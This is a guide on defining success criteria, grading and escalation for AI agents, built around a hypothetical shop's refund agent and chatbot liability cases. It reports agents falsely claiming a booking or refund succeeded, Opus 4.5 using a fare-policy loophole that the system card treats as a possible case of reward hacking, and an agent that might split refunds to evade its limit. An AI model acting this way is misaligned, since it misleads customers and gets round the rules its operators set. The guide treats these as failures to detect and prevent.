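# How product owners set success criteria, monitoring and human escalation for AI agents

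## What an AI agent is and what its product owner decides

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions over several steps, such as issuing a refund or editing a file. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can change databases, files and bank accounts on behalf of the company that runs it. Companies use agents to handle questions from customers and staff, prepare insurance approvals and sort out software incidents.

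Somebody in the company therefore has to state what the agent should do and judge whether it does it well enough to ship. That person is the product owner, even if their job title is product manager, head of customer support or founder. Much of the published advice on the job comes from companies that sell agents or tools for testing them, and outsiders have checked little of it.

### The refund agent

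A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests in 2,000 conversations a day. (All the shop's numbers are invented.) The agent has six tools. Three only read information. They check a customer's identity against the account records, look up orders and deliveries, and fetch the returns policy. The other three change something by issuing a refund, sending a confirmation email, or passing the case to the support team.

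A customer writes that a $64 lamp arrived with a cracked base and that she wants her money back. The shop's AI agent handles her request with five tool calls and no employee involved. The model receives her message, the shop's standing instructions and a list of tools, and outputs a request to run the identity check. The software around the model runs the check and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then outputs its next request. Each later call works the same way. The order look-up returns one lamp, delivered nine days ago and paid for by card. The policy look-up shows that the shop allows refunds on damaged goods for 30 days. The agent then calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount, and the tool adds a row to the shop's refunds table and sends an instruction to the payment provider. Finally, the agent sends a confirmation email and tells the customer that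 the money will reach her card within five working days.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines useful terms for testing such an agent. The transcript, or trace, is the full record of the run, with every message, tool call and result. The outcome is the state of the world afterwards, here the row in the refunds table. They have separate names because the transcript may not match the outcome.

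To test the agent, the shop sets up a copy of its database with a made-up customer and a made-up broken lamp. The test case, called a task, consists of the customer's request, the starting data and a statement of what should happen. Each attempt at the task is a trial. A grader scores the transcript or the outcome. The grader can be code that checks for the $64 row, a second language model that rates the conversation's clarity (a model judge), or a person. Giving the agent a task and grading what it did is called an evaluation.

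Anthropic's own example is a refund task with a frustrated customer. Code checks that the database shows the ticket as resolved and the refund as processed. It also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less, sent a confirmation, and finished within ten turns. A model judge checks for empathy and a clear explanation. The identity check is needed because the database row is the same whether the refund goes to the buyer or an impostor.

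Any such test measures the model and the surrounding software together. If the shop rewrites the agent's standing instructions or changes how the order look-up presents its results, it has a different agent, even with the same model, and last month's scores no longer apply.

### Why ordinary acceptance tests fall short

An acceptance test for ordinary software feeds in a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. Once the software passes, teams assume it will keep passing until somebody changes the code. This still works for parts of the refund agent, but not for the agent as a whole. The refund tool, for example, is ordinary software, so engineers can check that it rejects negative amounts and writes one row rather than two.

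An agent can respond to the same complaint about the same lamp with a different sequence of tool calls each time. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on a task in 75% of trials. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which may not be true if files or cached data are left over from an earlier trial. If the refund agent gets 95% of its conversations right, it will mishandle about 100 customers a day, yet a tester would need 14 runs to have a better than even chance of seeing at least one failure.

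Errors also carry over from step to step. If an agent gets each of five steps right 99% of the time, it gets the whole task right about 95% of the time (0.99^5 = 0.951). Real runs are less predictable, because an agent sometimes notices a mistake and recovers, and sometimes an early mistake makes everything after it wrong. Suppose the customer has bought two lamps and the agent picks the wrong order. It then applies the policy correctly to that order, refunds that order's correct price, and sends an accurate confirmation of the wrong refund. Testing each step on its own would show four of the five working correctly.

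An agent can also report success when nothing has happened. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked" when the database may hold no reservation. In the shop, the refund call might time out and the agent might still promise the money within five days. A test that checks only the reply would pass the agent, and the customer would believe the promise until the money failed to arrive.

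A test can also fail an agent that did well. Anthropic describes a benchmark task about booking a flight in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's view, served the user better than the expected answer would have. Better tests can't settle whether a shop's refund agent should find loopholes for customers, so the product owner has to decide.

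### Four decisions, and the people who help make them

The product owner makes four decisions. The first is what counts as good. The product owner sets this out in success criteria, each a written statement of required behaviour with a way to measure it and a threshold that counts as good enough. The second is what to monitor once the agent is live. Nobody at the shop will read 2,000 transcripts a day, so the product owner has to choose signals, such as refunds that the agent promised but the table does not contain. The third is when a person takes over, which is called escalation. A shop that escalates almost everything pays for an agent that does little more than pass messages to staff, while one that escalates almost nothing leaves angry customers and unusual cases to the agent. The fourth is which faults to fix first, because the engineers cannot fix everything at once. Among 100 faulty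 conversations a day, some will involve a curt tone and a few will involve money sent to the wrong person.

No product owner knows enough to make these decisions alone. Engineers know what the tools can do and what the logs record. The shop's returns manager is the domain expert, who knows that a cracked base on this particular lamp usually means a packing fault and that the supplier pays. Support staff receive the escalated cases and hear the complaints first. Risk and legal staff know the fraud patterns and which promises the shop must keep under consumer law.

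Anthropic has tried several ways of dividing the testing work. In the arrangement it found most effective, a dedicated team owns the core test infrastructure, while domain experts and product teams contribute most of the tasks and run the evaluations. Its reasoning is that the people closest to users and requirements are best placed to define success, and it even encourages product managers, customer success managers and salespeople to write tasks. Two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about what the agent should do in an unusual case, and writing that case down as a task reveals the disagreement.

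This is one company's account of its own experience. It gives no data and doesn't describe the arrangements that worked less well. It also suggests that non-engineers write their tasks with Claude Code, which Anthropic sells. The advice assumes a company large enough to have a dedicated team, whereas the shop would probably have one engineer working on this a few days a month. The core of the advice still applies at that size. The engineer keeps the test machinery running, and the returns manager says what a correct refund looks like.

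### The conflict of interest

The product owner usually has adoption targets and also sets the quality bar that the agent must meet before release, and these responsibilities can conflict. Lowering the refund agent's threshold from 97% to 95% is a small edit to a document, but it raises the number of faulty conversations the shop tolerates from 60 to 100 a day.

A product owner can lower the standard for success without acting in bad faith. Suppose the target is the share of conversations that the agent finishes without human help. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer who then gives up, that counts as a success. Every escalation counts against the target, even when it should happen. Choosing easy test tasks is a similar but less obvious temptation, because a test set full of simple broken-lamp cases will produce a high score.

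Correcting honest mistakes in a test can still bias its results. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found real faults in the grading and the tasks, and the score rose to 95% after repairs and a switch to a less restrictive set-up around the model. People tend to look for faults in a test when a score disappoints them, but rarely when it pleases them. A team with a target will therefore tend to find the graders that reject good work and miss the ones that accept bad work.

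The shop has several possible remedies. It can set the threshold in writing before anyone sees a result. It can let somebody without an adoption target stop a release, and the head of support is a natural candidate because her staff deal with the failures. It can take tasks from the support queue and the bug tracker, as Anthropic recommends for other reasons, so that the product owner does not choose all of them. It can also have somebody outside the product team read a sample of the transcripts that passed.

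There is almost no evidence for any of this. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of agents whose quality bar was set by an independent person with agents whose bar was set by the product owner. Anthropic's division of labour is the closest to a tried remedy, but it is only partial, because the product team gives up control of the testing infrastructure but still writes most of the tasks and runs them. Anthropic recommends this division because test sets decay without an owner, and does not discuss the conflict of interest. The case for the remedies rests on common sense about targets, which seems enough to justify the ones that take little effort, such as writing the threshold down first.

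### What teams were doing in 2025

A threshold fixed in advance needs a set of tasks to apply it to, and many teams have had none. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the best independent study of practice. It is an International Conference on Machine Learning paper by researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, IBM, the bank Intesa Sanpaolo and elsewhere. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the engineers behind 20 agents, 14 in production and six in pilots, all with real users. They also ran an online survey that drew 306 valid responses. The main results come from the 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use.

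Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set (a curated collection of tasks with expected results). They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. The other five teams had built their own sets, four of them from material the company already had, such as logs and support tickets.

In the survey, 68% of agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, based on 60 answers, and 47% ran for fewer than five. (The abstract has "at most 10", but the body of the paper has "fewer than 10".) Of the 31 people who answered a question about evaluation methods, 23 (74%) used human evaluation, in which experts, operators or users check the output, and 52% used a model judge. Even if the 31 had been a random sample, which they were not, the true share using human evaluation could be anywhere from about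 57% to 86%. Respondents could also choose several methods, so the abstract's phrase that teams "depend primarily on human evaluation" is stronger than the question supports.

The refund agent would have been one of the more autonomous systems in this group. Its five tool calls are well under the ten-step limit, but in a routine case no one intervenes after them. More agents served a company's own employees (52%) than outside customers (40%). Six interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. For customer-facing agents, interviewees described fixed sequences of actions and mandatory human approval at critical steps.

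Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through their professional network and expanded from there. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and some companies do not let their staff talk. The researchers distributed the survey through Berkeley events and their own contacts. People who attend a summit on agents are probably more engaged with the subject than the average team, which would make the missing benchmark sets more worrying, though this sample is not enough to confirm that. Pan and colleagues ask readers not to treat the percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. The study also received gifts from Google, Amazon, IBM and other companies with an interest in agents, though the interviewers had no tie to the teams they questioned.

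The study is also dated. At the time of the interviews, teams were building on models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which several newer generations have since replaced. The step limits are the figures most likely to have changed, since teams set them partly because longer runs went wrong. The interviewees were engineers, so the study offers little evidence on how product owners decide what counts as success or whether anyone checks them.

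When 29 respondents ranked their challenges, one (about 3%) put transparency and governance first. That category includes the question of who is liable for an agent's decisions.

### Who answers for what the agent says and does

Courts have begun to take up that question, and so far they have held a company responsible for an agent it puts on its own website. An early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision about a refund from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduced fare, but did not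 get a refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot, and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. That sum is small, but a shop with 2,000 conversations a day faces a larger risk, because an agent that misstates the policy once may misstate it to everyone who asks.

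A German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, reached a similar result in May 2026. A chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments, told visitors that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They held no such qualification, and a consumer association sued. The court ordered the company to stop making the claim. It did not matter that, according to the company, an outside firm had built the chatbot and given it only correct information. A case note by the law firm CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), lists the judgment as not final, with leave to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

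In the Hamm case, the company quickly stopped the false answers after the complaint by adding an instruction to the model and a filter on the German word for a medical specialist. The judges treated this easy fix as proof that the company controlled the chatbot and could have done the same before launch. Patients were bound to ask about qualifications, and the judges held it against the company that nobody had tested such an obvious question. They left open what would follow if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question.

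*The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the Canadian and German decisions as a possible move towards strict liability in effect, where a company is liable however careful it was. That fits Hamm, where the judges treated the false answers as the company's own conduct. It fits Moffatt less well, because that claim succeeded on negligence, and an airline with records of careful testing might have been able to argue that it took reasonable care.

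Warning users that the machine can make mistakes seems to offer little protection. The Hamm judges rejected the argument that consumers know chatbots are unreliable. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) report with approval that the court in a separate German case rejected the defence that users can check Google's AI search summaries for themselves. According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, that ruling is a temporary injunction from the Regional Court of Munich over false claims about two publishers, so it too may change.

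As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no comparable decision in the United States. But California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still dispute causation, foreseeability and how much of the fault belongs to others.

A Chinese court reached the opposite result. A user asked a general AI service about a university, and the service invented a campus, insisted that it existed, and promised compensation if it was wrong. The law firm Gowling WLG puts the promised amount at 100,000 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim in January 2026, and the judgment is final. The news site Sixth Tone reports that the court held that an AI cannot make binding declarations of its own and that the developer had not authorised it to make any on the company's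 behalf. A shop would struggle to use that defence, because it deployed the refund agent to deal with customers on its behalf and gave it a tool that pays them.

In 2026 a BMW dealership in Toronto honoured its chatbot's mistaken offer of C$27,162.79 for a customer's used car without a court case, after the broadcaster CBC News contacted it. According to The Drive, the dealership said an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to mistake the amount the customer owed for the amount the dealership would pay.

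All of these disputes were about statements, not about an agent that moved money through its own tool call or wrongly refused to. AB 316 is broad enough to cover such a case because it refers to harm from an AI system rather than to statements. A court that attributes a chatbot's statement to the company would probably also attribute to it a refund that its software paid out.

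## Writing down what good behaviour means

A company that is responsible for its agent's refunds should know beforehand which refunds it wants. Most product owners begin with a vaguer goal, such as "the agent should be helpful". To turn this into a success criterion, they have to choose a quality, a measurement and a threshold. The quality is what the company wants, for instance that customers with a valid claim get their money. The measurement is how the company checks whether this happens, such as by comparing the refunds table with the returns manager's own verdict on each case. The threshold is the result that counts as good enough.

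### How "helpful" causes arguments

Suppose a model judge rates 92% of the refund agent's test conversations as helpful, and the product owner wants to release the agent. The head of support objects that the agent politely turned away customers with valid claims. An engineer noticed that the judge approved a conversation in which the agent promised money and never sent it. The finance manager accepts the score but thinks 160 unhelpful conversations a day are too many.

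The head of support wants to judge the agent on whether its decisions are correct rather than pleasant, the engineer distrusts the measurement, and the finance manager disputes the threshold, though all three think they are arguing about whether the agent is helpful. Rewriting the agent's instructions would not settle any of these disagreements. The product owner has to choose which quality to measure and work out what failures cost before setting the threshold, and somebody has to compare transcripts with the judge's scores to check whether the measurement works.

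*LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting model judges, recommends defining the concept first and then the criteria that represent it, regardless of which tool will do the scoring. Teams often start with the tool's scores instead, because testing products come with ready-made ones for helpfulness or coherence. Husain and Shankar, who teach a course on evaluation to engineers and product managers, call such scores a waste of time except for finding conversations worth reading (*Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, 2025).

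An exact test can still measure the wrong thing. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, compares the database after each conversation with the expected one, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes as an unambiguous success criterion. But the *Benchmark* page for the airline part of the test on Princeton HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, lists known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 tasks. According to the page, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the written policy forbade it to cancel, so agents that correctly followed the policy were marked wrong.

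### From complaints to test tasks

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, plus whatever the team already checks by hand before a release. A small set is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, but it is too small to check for rare failures. An agent that paid a wrong refund in one conversation out of 50 would get through 50 tasks without a wrong refund about 36% of the time (0.98^50).

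A shop that has not launched its agent can use old tickets its staff handled. Husain and Shankar suggest filling the gaps with invented requests. The team lists the ways requests vary, such as the reason for the return, the days since delivery and the customer's mood. It writes about 20 combinations by hand, then has a language model produce more and turn them into messages. Husain and Shankar warn against relying on invented material in specialised fields, or where nobody can check whether it is realistic.

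Each task should be clear enough that two domain experts would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. A first draft might read, "A customer reports a broken vase late. The agent should respond appropriately." The returns manager might expect a refund and the head of support a refusal. A better draft says that the $38 vase arrived 34 days ago, that the order record shows the customer first reported the damage on day 28, and that the policy allows refunds on damaged goods for 30 days. The experts may still disagree, because the policy doesn't say whether the first report or the refund request has to fall within the 30 days. The returns manager decides that the first report counts, and the shop adds this to the policy that the agent reads, so a $38 refund is now the only right answer.

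A high rate of agreement between experts can be misleading, because two people who pass most transcripts will often agree by chance. Suppose the two experts each pass 36 of the same 40 transcripts and agree on 90% of their verdicts. Two people who each passed 90% at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, which Husain and Shankar recommend when several people grade, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this example it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a kappa that far below 1, the wording of the criteria probably needs more work.

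The agent must also be able to find out everything that the grader checks. Anthropic describes coding tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests looked for it at one specific path. *SABER* (2025) reports a similar fault in τ-bench's retail tasks, where a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but the account has several, so the agent can only guess which one the task's author meant.

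The next step is to add a reference solution, a worked answer that passes all the graders. For the vase, it consists of an identity check, the order and policy look-ups, a $38 refund and an email. Running it proves that the task is solvable and that the graders accept a correct answer. The agent should not have to follow the same steps exactly, though. Anthropic found that tests requiring an exact sequence of tool calls were too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the author did not expect. In the shop's case, the agent can look up the policy and the order in either sequence, as long as it checks the customer's identity before giving the refund.

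Finally, the set needs cases in which the agent should hold back. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude.ai app, it wanted the model to avoid needless searches but still research thoroughly when a question required it. Tests that covered only questions needing a search might have produced a model that searched for almost everything. The team therefore mixed questions that the model should look up, such as the weather, with ones that it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. The team still needed many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests to get the balance right. Similarly, if every test customer for the refund agent deserves a refund, an agent that pays everybody scores 100%, so the shop also needs test customers who ask too late, return worn-out goods or claim a refund on somebody else's order.

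### The refund agent's specification

The 2026 survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* divides an agent's requirements into intended behaviour, operating constraints and quality. The shop's specification roughly follows that division and adds the cases a person should handle. The agent's limit in the table is the largest refund the shop lets it pay without approval.

| Part | Requirement | Measurement | Threshold |
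|---|---|---|---|
| Required outcome | The agent pays the right amount or gives a refusal that the policy supports | Code compares the result with the returns manager's verdict | At least 95% of the ordinary requests it finishes |
| Required outcome | Every refund that the agent promises exists | A model judge lists the promises and code looks for them in the refunds table | At least 99.5% of promised refunds |
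| Forbidden act | Paying the wrong person, order or amount | Code compares the refunds table with the returns manager's verdict | At most 0.5% of all conversations |
| Forbidden act | Paying before the identity check succeeds | Code checks the sequence of tool calls | None |
| Forbidden act | Paying more than the agent's limit in total on one order | Code adds up the refunds for each order | None |
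| Manner | The agent explains its decision clearly and politely | A model judge scores it and support staff check a sample | At least 90% of conversations |
| Cases for a person | The agent passes on suspected fraud, injuries, legal threats, refunds above its limit, questions that the policy does not answer, and requests for a person | Staff label the cases and code checks for a transfer | At least 98% of such cases |
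| Cases for a person | The agent does not pass on ordinary requests without need | Staff label the cases and code checks for a transfer | At most 10% of ordinary requests |

The last row is there because an agent could otherwise meet the specification by passing every conversation to the support team.

The thresholds depend on how much damage each failure does, so it helps to turn the percentages into daily numbers. At 2,000 conversations a day, 0.5% allows ten wrong refunds. If each costs as much as the $64 lamp, the shop loses up to $640 a day. Tightening the limit to 0.1% would save $512 of that, which is worthwhile only if the extra checks, delays and staff time cost less. The threshold for manner allows 200 poor explanations a day, because an apology usually repairs the damage. The specification also has to define what each percentage is a share of. If half of all conversations end in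 a refund, 0.5% of refunds is five a day rather than ten.

The standard is stricter for promises than for ordinary decisions because a customer may rely on a promise, as Jake Moffatt did with Air Canada's chatbot. No test can prove that a language model will never do something, so the shop should write "none" only where ordinary software can enforce it. Here the refund tool rejects any payment that lacks a successful identity check or exceeds the limit.

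The 95% needs a baseline, and the obvious one is the accuracy of the shop's own staff. The returns manager could grade a sample of old cases without knowing who handled them. If staff decided 93% of them correctly, an agent at 95% would be an improvement, but if they decided 99% correctly, the agent would be less accurate and the savings would have to justify the difference.

The shop should score forbidden acts separately from tone. Suppose it instead averages three percentages: ordinary requests decided correctly, conversations without a wrong refund, and conversations with a good tone. The current agent gets 95%, 99.5% and 80%, an average of 91.5%. A new version gets 95%, 97% and 92%, an average of 94.7%. The score rises by about three points even though wrong refunds rise from 10 a day to 60. Altunyan (2026), in *Evals for PMs*, a guide from the testing-software company Braintrust, warns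 of the same effect and recommends a separate score for each quality.

One of the nine practitioners observed for *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) wanted separate limits for different criteria, because some failures were tolerable but for other criteria "this must absolutely pass". Anthropic allows for this by combining weighted scores with compulsory checks. It also recommends partial credit, since an agent that verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails at once. Partial credit helps engineers see progress, but it should not count towards release, because the customer still has no refund.

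Husain and Shankar prefer several pass-or-fail checks to a rating from one to five. People disagree about the difference between a three and a four, and they tend to choose the middle of the scale when a decision is hard.

Descript, whose agent edits videos, divides its tests in a similar way. According to Anthropic, they cover three dimensions: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well." These correspond roughly to the shop's forbidden acts, required outcomes and manner. Descript first graded by hand, then moved to model judges that use criteria set by the product team, and people check the grading periodically. Anthropic gives no results, so the example shows only that one company found the division workable.

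### When a rule permits what its author wanted to prevent

A clear rule can still allow something that its author wanted to rule out. The flight-booking task that Opus 4.5 failed comes from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's policy barred flight changes on basic economy bookings but let any passenger change cabin. A simulated customer in distress wanted to fly two days later. The answer key required the agent to refuse, but Opus 4.5 worked out that it could upgrade him to a higher cabin, at his expense, and then change the flights, which the policy allowed in that cabin.

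Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents the solution as insightful and legitimate, but grants that in other contexts such a move could count as reward hacking, in which a model meets a goal in an unintended way. The system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model, is more critical. It treats the upgrade as a route to an outcome that the policy was meant to prevent, and reports another loophole in which the model cancelled a booking and made a new one. The customer got his flight and the airline collected an upgrade fee. But if the airline sells basic economy cheaply because those tickets are inflexible, the agent has undermined the product.

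The system card also shows that a faulty test can hide differences between models. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the smaller Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic corrected the tasks, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. The size of the gain calls for some caution, because the corrections covered other faults besides loopholes and Anthropic was correcting a test of its own models. Anthropic also reports, without giving figures, that Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes once the policy stated that it was meant to prevent modifications by any route.

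In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) found that gaps in the policy affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. Cao, who works at the travel-technology company Amadeus, ran three models four times on each task. The models succeeded in 37% of runs on the affected tasks and 51% on the rest. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the gaps, because Cao confirmed loopholes only in tasks that an agent had failed at least once, while the rest could include tasks that every run passed.

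Cao's account of the repairs is more useful to a product owner. The benchmark's maintainers rewrote individual tasks instead of the policy. As a result, they allowed the upgrade route in one task and forbade it in another, although one more sentence in the policy would have settled both. The retail policy also had gaps, but they caused no failures because the retail tools rejected the actions in question.

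The refund agent could find a similar loophole. If the shop tells it to refer any refund above its limit to a person, it might split the refund for a set of chairs into two smaller ones. The specification therefore limits the total refunded for each order, and the refund tool can enforce this without relying on the agent's interpretation of the rule.

Cao found all 17 gaps by reading the two policies, before looking at any transcripts, and the returns manager could use the same method. For each clause, she would ask whether it covers the situation, what happens at its boundaries, how it combines with other clauses and what it takes for granted. The shop's 30-day rule for damaged goods does not mention gifts or explain when the 30 days end. It leaves open whether a customer who has already received a replacement can also claim a refund. It also assumes that everybody agrees on whether a scratch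 is damage.

When the answer key and the policy conflict, either may be wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) attributes a failed run to the test only if the agent followed the written policy, reasonably met the user's needs, and failed mainly because of a fault in the specification. It gives the agent the benefit of the doubt where the policy is ambiguous, so it favours the letter of the policy. *PolicyBank* (2026) instead treats the written policy as flawed and the answer key as a record of what the organisation really requires. That may suit a company where experienced staff follow unwritten rules. At the shop, someone can ask the returns manager which is right.

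### Criteria that change as people read outputs

People notice some gaps in their criteria only when they read a system's outputs. Shankar and colleagues gave their nine practitioners a prototype tool that suggested criteria and built graders for them. The example task was to check how well a model had picked out named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but their criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

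Some participants added criteria when they met a new kind of error, and others reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two began by requiring every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the outputs failed, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of them also gave bad grades to outputs that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

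The change from "every" to "most" may have corrected a rule that was too strict, or a product owner with a release date may have loosened a rule that the agent kept breaking. The score rises in both cases, so the shop needs to record why the rule changed. Arize, which sells tools for tracing and testing agents, recommends giving each criterion an owner, a narrow definition, examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and a note of why it changed. The shop could also regrade older transcripts whenever a definition changes, and require the head of support, who has no adoption target, to approve any change to a threshold.

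The study was small and used short pieces of text rather than agents that take actions. Later work is consistent with its finding but doesn't test it on a large scale. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of a chatbot project, experts made their criteria more descriptive during the first review, then found that they disagreed with some of the model judge's rankings. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool that derives criteria from examples, but cites Shankar and colleagues for the claim that people's criteria drift.

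People can also become stricter or more lenient while the criteria stay the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), participants rated the same control ideas in two waves, and the researchers corrected for drift by subtracting each person's change on those ideas from their later ratings of AI-generated ones. The shop could keep 30 old transcripts for the same purpose. If the returns manager passes 27 of them in January and 24 in April, she has become stricter, and a ten-point fall in the agent's score over that period may be entirely due to her stricter grading.

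### Whether the criteria should come first

Anthropic's guide, by Mikaela Grace and three colleagues, recommends "eval-driven development", in which a team writes tests for a planned ability before the agent has it, then improves the agent until it passes. It is not obvious that tests should come first if people discover their criteria by reading outputs. But writing tests early forces people to decide what success means, and saves them from having to work out the criteria later from a live system. Altunyan also wants product managers to define their main users and use cases before any testing, although she needs only five to ten examples to begin.

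Husain and Shankar answer "Generally no" to whether teams should practise eval-driven development. In their view, language models can fail in too many ways to predict, so teams that write tests in advance spend time on errors that never happen. They recommend reading at least 100 transcripts, sorting the failures into groups and writing tests for the ones that matter. Their supporting research is the criteria-drift study, which Shankar led, so it is not independent evidence.

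Teams can also make a lot of progress on a product using expert intuition and user feedback, without formal tests. Anthropic developed Claude Code, its coding agent, by iterating quickly on feedback from employees and outside users. It added tests later, first for narrow qualities such as concision and file edits, then for harder ones such as over-engineering. Anthropic acknowledges in its guide that teams can get "surprisingly far" this way before an agent is in production and growing. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark set either, though their agents already had real users.

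Claude Code's early history is weak evidence that the same approach would work for a shop. Its users could mostly inspect the code and had good reason to complain when it was wrong. The shop's customers will complain if the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but few will report that it paid them too much. Feedback would therefore tend to make the agent more generous, and the shop would learn about the overpayments from its accounts.

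The written positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Anthropic takes its first tasks from real failures, which is also where Husain and Shankar look. Husain and Shankar make an exception for constraints where the team knows exactly what success looks like, such as never mentioning competitors, and this covers the identity check and the refund limit. Part of Anthropic's case for early tests depends on its own business. It often builds features that work "well enough" today but are bets on what models will be able to do in a few months. If the agent starts with a low pass rate on a set of tests, rerunning them on a new model shows which bets were right, but this is of little use to a shop with a fixed returns policy.

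They disagree about whether to write tests for failures nobody has seen. The answer seems to depend on how much harm the first failure would do. The shop can wait to see how its agent is curt before writing tests for that, but it should test the identity check before an impostor gets a refund.

They also differ on who decides the right answer. Anthropic wants tasks on which two experts would agree, while Husain and Shankar want most companies to appoint one expert as a "benevolent dictator" on quality. The shop can do both. The returns manager can decide the right answer, and the head of support can check that the task is clear enough for someone else to reach it.

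Nobody in this dispute has compared teams that wrote their criteria first with teams that did not. The shop could reasonably list the forbidden acts and the cases to hand to a person before building anything, then treat the rest of the specification as a draft until the returns manager has read some transcripts. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study, who had chosen criteria before grading anything, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

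## Testing the agent and deciding whether to release it

The shop now has a draft specification and an agent to check against it, and must choose who or what will grade the test conversations.

### Code, model judges and people

Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever possible, using a model judge where code won't work, and using people sparingly to check the other two. The table compares the three on the refund task. It assumes a model judge costs two cents per conversation and a person spends six minutes on each at $30 an hour.

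| Grader | What it can verify | Cost for 2,000 conversations | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The refund exists for the right order and amount, and the identity check came first | Almost nothing | Rejects a correct result in an unexpected form, and misses whatever nobody wrote a rule for |
| Model judge | The agent was polite, explained its decision and relied on the policy it looked up | About $40 | Gives different verdicts on the same transcript, or accepts a fluent explanation of a wrong decision |
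| Person | The decision was right, even where the policy is unclear | About $6,000 and 200 hours | Gets tired, disagrees with colleagues, and grows stricter or more lenient |

It is practical to run code on every trial, so code should answer every factual question. The shop can often split a question so that code answers most of it, as its specification does for promised refunds.

Model judges need narrow questions. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each quality, giving it a written rubric and letting it answer "Unknown" when the transcript lacks the information. A person should then grade the unknowns, because if the shop left them out and the judge was mostly unsure about poor conversations, the agent's score would rise even though the agent had not improved. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* adds that a judge should cite the passage that supports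 each verdict, so that a reviewer can check it without rereading the whole transcript.

### When the path matters

The shop can grade most of the refund agent's work by the outcome alone. The identity check is an exception, because the refunds table looks the same whether or not the agent did the check. The shop therefore needs some test tasks in which an impostor asks for a refund, and a grader that reads the transcript to see whether the agent verified who was asking.

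That grader's one rule should be that a successful identity check comes before the first refund call. A grader that accepted the check anywhere in the transcript would pass an agent that issued the refund before checking identity.

The shop's refund tool rejects any payment without an identity check, so a payment the agent attempts too early won't go through. The grader should still count the rejected attempts. An agent that often tries to pay too early has misunderstood its instructions, and the tool's rejection is the only safeguard against a wrong payment.

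The agent's path also helps explain failures. An outage at the payment provider and a mix-up between two orders both leave the customer without the right refund, but only the mix-up requires changing the agent. A successful result can also be misleading because, as Arize points out, an agent may retry until it gets the right answer by chance.

### Checking the model judge against people

The shop uses a model judge to score manner, with a threshold of 90%. To check the judge, support staff grade a sample of conversations without seeing its verdicts. Comparing their grades with the verdicts gives the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good conversations it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of poor conversations it fails.

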